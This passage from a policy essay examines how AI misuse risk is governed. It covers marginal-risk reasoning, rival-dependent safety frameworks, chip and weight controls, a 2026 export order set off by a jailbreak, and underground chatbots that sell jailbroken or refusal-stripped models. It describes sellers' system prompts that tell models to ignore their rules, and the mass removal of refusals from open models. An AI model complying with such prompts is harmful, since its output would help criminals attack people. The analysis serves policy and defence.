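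The time gained by restricting models does not add up across releases. If unrestricted models always trail the best restricted ones by six months, attackers are still only six months behind after ten restricted releases. Defenders keep the repairs they make, however, so a developer that keeps holding back its newest model gives them a series of short head starts, and the value of each depends on how much they repair during it.

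### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

As alternatives to its model improve, a developer may wonder why it should accept the burden of safeguards that attackers can avoid. Developers often answer by estimating marginal risk, and the estimate depends on which other tools they count as already available.

If each of the 1,000 attackers in the invented example has a 0.5% chance of success without AI, 4.5% with the best substitute and 5% with a new model, then on average 5 attacks succeed without AI, 45 with the substitute and 50 with the new model. Releasing the new model without safeguards adds 45 successful attacks compared with a world without AI, but only 5 compared with the current world, where attackers already have the substitute. A developer deciding on a release needs the smaller figure, because withholding its model would not remove the substitute, while a government deciding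 how much to spend on defence needs to know that AI has raised the total from 5 to 50.

The baseline for judging one developer's safeguards includes other developers' decisions. Suppose two companies have equally capable models that give each of 1,000 attackers a 5% chance of success, and the next best model gives 1%. While both companies keep safeguards that block the same 90% of attackers, who use the next best model instead, 14 attacks succeed. If one company drops its safeguards, every attacker can use its model, and 50 succeed. The other company can then correctly say that dropping its own safeguards would add no successful attacks. Once both have dropped their safeguards, neither can prevent any attacks by restoring its own alone, although together they could prevent 36.

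Marginal risk still gives the right answer about one company's choice when the other companies' choices are fixed. It cannot show whether the companies should act together, and relying on it may discourage them from trying.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Some developers have written a comparison with rivals into their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out what safeguards a dangerous model needs. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". In a 2026 document on its legal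 obligations, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the required protections were in place. In the third version, published in 2026, Anthropic argued that some such commitments make sense only if other companies match them, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The version in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors and a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry.

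Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Each company can point to another that does less, as in the example of the two companies. OpenAI's conditions limit this only partly, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's system is high-risk, whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and whether relaxing OpenAI's own would add risk. The last condition is easiest to meet once a rival has already caused the harm.

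The promise to remain more protective is a better restraint, because a company that keeps it should not give careful rivals an excuse to relax their own safeguards. But the promise sets no firm minimum when the other model has no lasting safeguards. One sufficiently dangerous open-weight release could therefore give every developer with such a clause a lasting reason to invoke it.

Developers reply that if one of them stopped while others continued, things would get worse. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, warns that developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".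 *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, says that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

This reply is a better argument against pausing alone than for weakening safeguards. A company that stops training models falls behind, but it can keep a classifier on a finished model and go on doing research, though it will annoy some customers and may lose a few. If the reply is right, much of the objection is too, because developers won't adopt the more demanding forms of restraint until all of them are bound to.

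### Controls on every developer, the weights and the chips

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their case for common controls on rogue actors, by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They think great powers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They argue that rogue actors are less predictable, so states have to limit what these actors can do, as they already do by controlling fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

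Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls at three points:

| What to control | How |
|---|---|
| Chips | Sellers need a licence that records each advanced AI chip, its buyer and any later transfer. Inspectors check that the chips are still there, and chips can switch themselves off in an unauthorised country |
| Weights | Companies guard them against insiders and well-resourced terrorists, and states agree not to allow the release of models above a set level of danger |
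| Access to hosted models | Developers train refusals, filter requests and answers, monitor use, and verify the identity of customers such as virologists before giving them dangerous capabilities |

Hendrycks and colleagues start with chips because these are physical objects that only a few companies can make. They also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. A chip could estimate its location from how long signals take to reach known landmarks, accurately enough to identify the country. They expect this to reduce smuggling but not end it.

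Hendrycks and colleagues make surprisingly modest demands on weight security and accept that a rival superpower may steal a model. To keep out a superpower's spies, American companies would have to remove many of their foreign researchers and move the rest to an isolated site. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of these companies, so this would drive away much of the talent that the United States depends on. When a model could help make weapons of mass destruction, Hendrycks and colleagues consider its public release a potentially far greater threat than its theft by a superpower, because release is irreversible and gives terrorists the same model as everyone else. They therefore want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

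In terms of the earlier formula, controls on chips and weights keep the substitute poor (holding down q), and safeguards on hosted models stop attackers from using the good model (raising e). Each makes the other more valuable, because a refusal matters more when attackers have no unrestricted model to turn to, and guarding the weights achieves little if anyone can get the same help through a website.

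Rival countries could agree to restrictions in order to protect themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States worked with the Soviet Union and China to control nuclear, biological and chemical arms for this reason. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an American programme helped secure its uranium and chemical weapons. China has as much reason as the United States to fear an engineered epidemic.

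The comparison between chips and uranium is weaker. The correlation shows that more computing power produces better models, but not that a particular dangerous ability will keep needing the same amount. Toner objects that the amount falls quickly. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one. Saxe estimated that running GLM-5.2 takes eight data-centre chips, and a system that locates chips to within tens or hundreds of kilometres will not find eight of them in a warehouse.

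There is still a more limited case for chip controls. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that computing power also improves a finished model's performance on complex hacking tasks. An adversary who already has the weights can therefore do less with them if chips are scarce. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware rather than uranium, and proposes controlling the use of models through cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. Such controls are easier to set up but miss anyone who runs a model privately.

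### The export order of June 2026

The US government came closest to this kind of control on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it could export either model or give any foreign national access, including the company's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

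The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, that jailbreak added almost no risk.

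Anthropic then proposed making this comparison part of an industry standard, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would get a low score for "capability gain" if existing tools, including weaker models, can already do what it unlocks. The standard would also score a jailbreak on how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it.

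The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that anyone could now download a model that people compared with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for long independent tasks, while the Trump administration was still debating what to do about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In late June the government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Fortune (2026), and on June 30 it withdrew the controls completely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks".

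By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique over 99% of the time but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. It had tightened its safeguards two weeks after a strong open-weight model came out. Developers do not always loosen their safeguards to match their least restricted rival, at least when they are under government scrutiny.

The events of these weeks show that an American order can take a hosted model away from the whole world within hours but cannot control weights published in China. They do not establish that restriction is futile. The order can hardly have caused the release of GLM-5.2, because four days is far too short to develop such a model. It is also unclear whether GLM-5.2 gave attackers what the order withheld, because it was compared with Opus 4.8, not Mythos 5.

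Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on limits for chips, weights and access. The order was also a poor test of that proposal, because the Commerce Department wrote to only one company about one jailbreak. Supporters of common controls can cite the same events as evidence that controlling a single developer is not enough.

### Proposals to ban open weights

In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) cites a source close to the administration who said that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby the administration to ban open-weight models. In July another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced a highly ranked model called Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights on July 27. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary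 Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign organisations on it.

Their complaint was about stolen technology rather than misuse. A ban on distilled models would permit an equally dangerous model trained without distillation, so a ban meant to prevent attacks would have to cover that model too, including when its developer is American.

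Uren opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models. The models are cheap, companies can run them without sharing sensitive data, and one had just proved useful to Hugging Face after an intrusion into its systems. A ban would also do little to stop attackers outside the US from downloading them.

China could do more, because its companies publish many of the strongest open models. Uren describes reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. He doubts that the government will long tolerate the release of ever more powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove, and he suspects that the best period for open models is ending. If he is right, that would support the claim that self-interest can lead rival states to the same restrictions. By autumn, Chinese companies had not stopped releasing open models, and people could already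 download GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered as capable as Mythos.

### The price of enforcement

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan object to nonproliferation mainly because of what governments would have to do to enforce it. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

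The June order had all three: the government acted on a demonstration rather than an attack, cut off a product available to hundreds of millions of people because a few might misuse it, and did so through an unpublished letter. Anthropic made a similar complaint, although it thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was enforceable to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think AI has no such physical bottleneck and that other states can match the best models within months. They regard chip export controls as a modest measure that does little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. A government that wanted to stop the spread would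 have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would stop.

They also give examples of the United States going too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose original version would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The final law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

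Hendrycks and colleagues say where to stop, at least for biology. They oppose open weights for models at the level of an expert virologist. They would rather hold developers liable for serious misuse than require a licence for every model, because good safeguards change too quickly for most agencies to keep up. They accept that other states will have powerful AI, and their plan can still work if China matches the best American model, but not if China publishes the weights of such a model.

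The encryption example is more relevant to hacking than to biology. The same model that attacks software can repair it, so restricting it leaves many people less secure, as restricting encryption did. Far fewer people have a legitimate need for expert help with dangerous viruses, and a developer could provide it through a hosted model after checking their identities. Banning the open release of only those models that can give such help would therefore do much less harm than a general ban on open weights. It would still require a reliable way to measure a model's skill at virology before release, including any skill others could add by fine-tuning, and the agreement of every country with a developer able to build such a model.

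## Whether malicious actors build models or modify those of others

A ban on publishing certain weights protects people only if malicious actors depend on weights that others publish. Criminals who could train capable models themselves would escape both the ban and the safeguards on hosted models. Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned of something like this four months after the launch of ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT* (2023), a report based on workshops with its own experts, Europol wrote that "dark LLMs" (large language models) "may become a key criminal business model of the future". It meant chatbots on the dark web (the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software) that have no safeguards, and models trained to give harmful answers. Europol expected these to help people with no prior knowledge commit crimes.

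Sellers appeared within months, but most of them had not trained a model.

### The first services for sale

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. The researchers examined 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, from November 2022 to October 2023, and found 14 services for sale. Adding free public projects brought their collection to 212. They obtained nine of the 14 paid services and tried to identify the model each one used. They read the source code where the seller supplied it, and otherwise examined the traffic between the service and its users or the page of the platform that hosted it.

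Lin and colleagues found only eight models behind the whole collection of services. BadGPT and XXXGPT passed customers' requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used older OpenAI models. FreedomGPT seemed to use a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, from which someone else had already removed the refusals. Most sellers had put their own instructions in front of an existing model. The researchers collected 182 different jailbreak prompts that the services used.

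Some sellers had no product. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT and never received access to any of them. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, also tried to buy FraudGPT. The seller sent a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency for a program to bypass the login page. WormGPT nevertheless earned more than $28,000 in two months, so revenue in this market shows that criminals want an unrestricted model but not that they are getting one.

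The original WormGPT, which went on sale in mid-2023, may be the closest match to Europol's forecast. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says it was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Its creator claimed to have trained it further on malware and other criminal material. If so, he trained a model for crime but started from one that others had built and given away. He closed the service within months because of the publicity, and other sellers took over the name.

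### What the later services ran on

Two of those later WormGPTs appeared on BreachForums, a site where criminals trade stolen data. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that the security company Cato Networks examined both and concluded that neither seller had built a model from scratch. One WormGPT sent its customers' requests to Grok, a hosted model from xAI, and the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Each seller wrote a system prompt, an instruction sent with every request, that told the model to ignore its rules.

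Xanthorox's creator went further and said that he had custom-built models on his own servers and did not rely on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, tested the chatbot and explain in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* why they doubt this. When they asked the chatbot for its system prompt, it gave them one that was largely a jailbreak. Someone who controls his own model can train it to comply, so he has little need to jailbreak it. The chatbot also identified itself as Google's Gemini Pro.

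A chatbot's answers about itself are poor evidence because models often get such things wrong, but Google confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models in violation of its terms. Xanthorox may also have used other models. In tests, it wrote good malicious code but could not browse the internet and did not know about fairly recent software flaws. Sancho and colleagues suspect that the seller left out browsing because Google might have noticed what customers were doing.

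Kriminal is a more recent example. Its seller promises criminals a chatbot with "no filters, no guardrails" and denies that it is a jailbreak. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reported in August 2026 that researchers at ThreatDown had found that Kriminal resells jailbroken access to Grok. Anyone can find the service through Google, and its prices are public.

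The seller of Luciferus also says he has his own model, with 120 billion parameters. Sophos, another security company, could not verify this. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The cheapest version answered a request for malware with an explanation in Russian and source code. Sophos did not run the code, so the test shows that Luciferus complies with such a request but not how well it writes malware.

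It is unknown whether the developers of WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT built their own models. WormGPT 4's developers will neither confirm nor deny that they trained or fine-tuned one, while KawaiiGPT's creator says that his is custom-built. Unit 42 calls both services purpose-built, but its tests show only what they will write, including a working script that encrypts a victim's files. There are hints, though no proof, that KawaiiGPT passes requests to somebody else's model. Unit 42 often had it running in under five minutes, and an update from its creator mentions developments involving Grok and Claude.

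| Service | First seen | Price | What it runs on | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (original) | Mid-2023 | €109 a month | Reportedly GPT-J, an open model | Press and company reports; Lin and colleagues paid and got nothing |
| Two later WormGPTs | October 2024 and February 2025 | Typically €60 to €100 a month | Mixtral and Grok | Cato Networks' analysis, in The Record |
| Xanthorox | October 2024 | $300 a month | At least partly Google's Gemini | Tests by Sancho and colleagues, and Google's confirmation |
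| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | Free | Unknown | Creator claims a custom model, according to Unit 42 |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | $50 a month | Unknown | Developers will not say, according to Unit 42 |
| Kriminal | Reported August 2026 | Five price levels | Grok | ThreatDown's research, in Todd |
| Luciferus | August 2026 | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, less on its website | Possibly Qwen | Sophos's low-confidence judgement, in Markovic |

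### Whether anyone trained a model from scratch

Investigators have not shown that any of these services runs on a model its seller trained from scratch. Several sellers who said or implied that theirs did were found to be lying. They all claimed to have built more than they had, because customers will pay more for a private model that no company can monitor or switch off. A seller who really had such a model would therefore have a strong reason to prove it.

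This is fairly good evidence about the services on sale but weaker evidence about criminals in general, because researchers can only examine what somebody advertises. A ransomware gang with a good model might keep it to itself, and Cato Networks saw some signs that criminals were recruiting AI experts to make custom unrestricted models. Even those experts would probably start from an open-weight model, which they could download for free, because training a new one takes a great deal of money, data and skill.

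Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes the dark web as a hub for malicious models that criminals build or adapt from legitimate products, and adds that criminals frequently rely on public models that they have jailbroken. It also says that criminals can tailor a model by giving it malware samples or guides to fraud, which takes few resources and does not require making a new model.

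The business of selling AI tools to criminals exists and seems to be growing. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported a surge of AI crime tools on the dark web in June, citing Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) covered another such service in August, and *DIG AI* (Underhill, 2026) covered one in October that researchers had first identified in 2025. It is doubtful that this is a "key" business model. WormGPT's $28,000 was a decent income for one seller, but about €250 million passed through Archetyp, a single drug market, in the five years before police closed it in 2025. Prices are also low, as one would expect if sellers mostly repackage what others supply. A cheap service can still do a lot of harm if it lets more people attempt attacks, so the sellers' income is a bad measure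 of the danger.

Europol was therefore right that people would sell chatbots without safeguards, and mostly wrong, so far, about how they would make them.

### Why the underlying model matters

Whether a criminal service resells access to a developer's model or runs its own copy of a model matters a great deal for safeguards, though the service's customers may not care. If a service resells jailbroken access to Grok or Gemini, the developer can find the account and close it, which cuts off all of the service's customers at once. The Record quotes Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks, who expects this to become a cat-and-mouse game, since the seller can open another account. Nobody can cut off a service this way if it runs Mixtral on a private server.

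A reseller can undo much of a safeguard's effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 attackers, a safeguard kept 900 away from a model that gave a 5% chance of success, and those 900 used a substitute that gave 1%. On average, 14 attacks succeeded. If a reseller finds a jailbreak and sells access to 400 of the 900, the average rises to 30, and closing the reseller's account brings it back to 14. If the substitute instead gives a 4.5% chance, the reseller adds only two successful attacks to the 45.5 expected without it. Catching resellers is therefore most useful while freely available models are poor.

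Sancho and colleagues thought that criminals had little choice but to jailbreak commercial models, because models they could run themselves were worse and cost more to operate. Cisco Talos also cites the cost of hardware, along with the risk of fraud by criminal sellers, as a reason to prefer legitimate services. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then. Sophos's researchers see Luciferus as the more stable kind of product, because a company can't disable it by fixing a jailbreak. If they are right about Qwen, criminal sellers may be starting to move from hosted models to open ones, but one uncertain case is not enough to tell.

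Legal businesses have also openly modified other developers' models. On August 31, 2026, a start-up released a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The original had come out earlier that month, and Lambert considered it as capable as Mythos. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (Sun Media, 2026), the company offers the modified model for offensive hacking, testing AI agents and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The company says the model keeps the original's reasoning and coding abilities and still will not produce sexual material about children or text about self-harm. Its intended customers are developers annoyed by the caution of models such as Fable 5.

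Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. The US government's voluntary checks on new models do not cover open-weight ones, and no federal policy requires developers to include safeguards. A criminal who can pass for an ordinary customer may be able to buy these capabilities from a US company instead of on the dark web.

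### How many modified models there are

Most people who want a modified model can get one for free. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is the most detailed count of these free models. The company searched Hugging Face for English, Chinese and Japanese terms suggesting that a model's refusals had been removed, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. The company then sorted them using GPT-5, which rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

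The rest included 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 repackaged copies, which are modified models compressed to run on an ordinary computer. There were also 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets for removing safeguards. At least 1,055 accounts had published originals, 61% of them only once. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. One of the three has a public system for requesting copies of particular models.

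Making modified models has become much easier. Before November 2025, it took some knowledge of how a model works inside, and accounts published about 89 original modified models a month. Then a program automated the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. Of the modified models, 57% derive from Western models, mainly Meta's Llama, and 38% from Chinese models, mainly Qwen. 10a Labs thinks people choose Qwen because it is popular and available, not because it is Chinese.

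10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a modified model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, security tools 16%, and document-processing tools 16%. GPT-5 classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards, and the rest as ambiguous. One person made two of the hacking tools by adding prompts and an interface to a model that others had modified, without changing the model itself.

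These numbers have some weaknesses, most of which 10a Labs points out. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand, so the 25% could be well off. The count is based on web pages, and two pages can hold the same model. It leaves out private collections and Chinese sharing sites, so the real supply could be larger. A published application may also have no users. People use stars to bookmark software they like, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each.

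More importantly, the number of modified models is a weak measure of how dangerous they are. The most common size was three to eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Such a model can write a scam message, but it is a poor substitute for Mythos. A single modified GLM-5.3 could give an attacker a much better substitute than a thousand more of these small models would.

An earlier study, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), analysed 8,608 modified models on Hugging Face and tested 20 of them. The tested models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, according to 10a Labs, which cites a preliminary version of the study, so attempts to remove refusals often leave some in place. Sokhansanj found that more than half of the models analysed came in a format meant for consumer hardware, but that people downloaded the full-quality versions most. This suggests that many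 users have better hardware than a cheap laptop, or want to modify the models further.

### Why copies outlast takedowns

When Hugging Face removes a modified model, it removes only one page. By then, other accounts may have converted the model into several formats and uploaded it to other sites, which have their own rules. Anyone who has downloaded it can upload it again. No central list of copies exists, and most people who make copies did not make the original. Only 24% of those who publish originals also publish copies.

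Each original had 2.4 copies on average, but the number varied widely. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies made by other people, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two, and some probably had none. Removing an obscure model soon after it appears may therefore work, at least until someone makes another, but removing a popular one after a few weeks will not, because other people will already have copied it.

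10a Labs suggests that action against the few large copying accounts would have more effect than action against the many producers. One of the three largest copying accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, since the data was collected. 10a Labs says that the 936 copies it had published persist elsewhere. Losing such an account would still slow the supply of new models, because somebody has to convert them. But the work is largely automatic, so another account could take over if there were enough demand.

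Takedowns could still reduce casual use. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications rose when modified models became easy to install, several months before the number of models jumped, so people seem to use what is convenient. Taking a model off the most popular sites would not stop a criminal group that has a copy, but it might stop some amateurs, who are least able to modify a model themselves.

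### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face has to decide which modified models to remove. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the online publication Transformer. A model without refusals will do these things on request, but its maker may not have designed it for them. How the policy applies therefore depends heavily on what the maker says the model is for.

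In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 that was labeled in its name as being for offensive hacking. Another version by the same person, without that label, stayed up, and users only had to accept some conditions to download it. Other people's models also stayed up, including a version of GLM-5.3 "built for offensive cybersecurity" whose makers say they tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others.

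A maker can easily get around a rule that depends on labels by changing the description without changing the weights. A rule against all models without refusals would be clearer, but it would affect thousands of models. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 on the site in July. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May that there were over 6,000 made with one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024.

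Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he still sees a difference between that and offering the modified models to everyone. The difference is the gap in skill between an amateur and a professional on RAND's scale, and a sharing site can choose whether to narrow it by hosting the modified models.

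### What people want these models for

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program that removes refusals from language models, calls refusals censorship. He told Stokel-Walker that removing them turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. In his view AI is a tool like a search engine, and criminals will use it as they use other tools. He also objects to a few large companies deciding what a model may answer. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent. Weidmann is working to keep his program available even if the large sites ban unrestricted models.

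Others mention more practical uses. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests models for AI developers, told NPR that models that never refuse requests help with security research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Hugging Face needed a less restrictive model after the July intrusion, but it did not need one that would write ransomware.

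Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research showed that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". That seems reasonable, since most people who download these models probably do not want to hurt anyone, and many just want fiction, sexual content or fewer lectures. The formula for attacks prevented depends on the few who do want to hurt someone and on how much the model helps them, not on the number of harmless users.

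Evidence about the few malicious users of modified models is mostly anecdotal, because the models run on private computers and developers have no record of their use. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI how much explosive it would take to destroy a skyscraper. On a crime forum, one user wanted an AI to make scam calls, and another recommended a program for removing refusals. Neither case shows that a model made an attack succeed. Hunter worries more about the models' tone than the information they provide. In his demonstrations, some modified models cheerfully encouraged a plan for a bomb, which could push an isolated person further toward violence.

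### States and their contractors

The evidence so far concerns people who advertise, buy or share models where researchers can look. Intelligence agencies do not sell their tools on forums, and on RAND's scale the most capable states can spend a thousand times as much on one operation as a criminal group can.

Public evidence shows that state hackers use models hosted by others. In a 2025 report mentioned by The Record, OpenAI said that Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and other governments had misused ChatGPT to write malware, produce disinformation and learn about targets. These governments may also have better private models, which would not appear in OpenAI's logs because OpenAI can only see use of its own service.

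In at least one documented case, a state institution has also adapted an open-weight model. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama into a military assistant called ChatBIT. Outsiders know about it because the researchers described it in an academic paper. The paper shows that such researchers are willing to use a foreign model, but not that anyone used ChatBIT in an operation or that it was good at hacking.

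In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, forecast that the most sophisticated uses of AI in hacking would be limited to groups with good training data, expertise in both AI and hacking, and plenty of resources. It saw a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states already had enough malware to train a model to produce new malware that could evade detection, but it did not say that any state had trained one. The forecast is nearly three years old, and AI agents have since given amateurs some of the expertise that the NCSC treated as scarce, but a large private collection of malware is still hard to get.

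Some further conclusions are reasonable even without direct evidence. A government with a leading developer on its territory could ask or order the developer to hand over the helpful-only version of its best model. The United States and China are in this position. Such a government would not need to train or jailbreak a model, or download one from Hugging Face. A state without a leading developer would more likely modify an open-weight model or try to steal a better one.

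Contractors probably depend on the models their government gives them. A hacking company with a few dozen employees could easily fine-tune an open-weight model on its own past operations, but it could hardly afford to train a leading one. Models could also pass between states and criminals. In its 2026 assessment, Europol reports that groups carrying out disruptive attacks for political ends increasingly use criminal networks as proxies, and it calls these groups just another customer for criminal services. A state that wants to hide its role might even prefer a cheap criminal chatbot to its own model, because using the chatbot would not reveal the state's identity.

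The lack of public evidence that a group has trained its own model is a better reason to doubt that criminal sellers have done so than that states have. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a group has trained one. If such a model would have come to light 90% of the time, finding no sign of it lowers the chance to about 9%. If it would have come to light only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%. These figures are invented, but a seller who wants customers is closer to the first case and an intelligence agency is closer to the second. It is safer to plan as if the most capable states already have unrestricted models about as good as the best their own companies can make.

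## What it costs to train, copy or steal a capable model

The most capable states can pay to train their own models. A criminal group or a poorer state may eventually do the same, depending on how fast training gets cheaper and whether copying or stealing someone else's model would cost even less.

### Why the largest spenders get there first

The cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls quickly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that labels photographs with 93% accuracy. It cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips had come to perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms needed fewer operations to reach the same result. In the paper's notation, a developer who invests i dollars gets f_h(i) operations, and its algorithms turn these into a model with performance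 p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance takes less investment, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same investment also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect. If costs fall sixfold in a year, someone with $17 million can train a model that would have cost $100 million a year earlier, while the company that spent the $100 million can spend the same amount again on a better one.

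Pilz and colleagues infer that dangerous capabilities will most likely appear first in the models of the largest spenders and reach others later. Governments can therefore deal with the most severe risks by overseeing a few companies, but only for a time. The companies can also use their lead for defence, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where even a much better model might not help defenders enough.

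How much the lead matters depends on the task. Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly any use. Scam emails may be similar, since a better model adds little when the message already fools the victim. But in a direct contest, such as a race to find the same flaw, even a small advantage can decide the outcome.

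The largest spenders have also raised their budgets faster than everyone else and kept some of their methods private, which widens the gap. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it.

### What training costs in 2026

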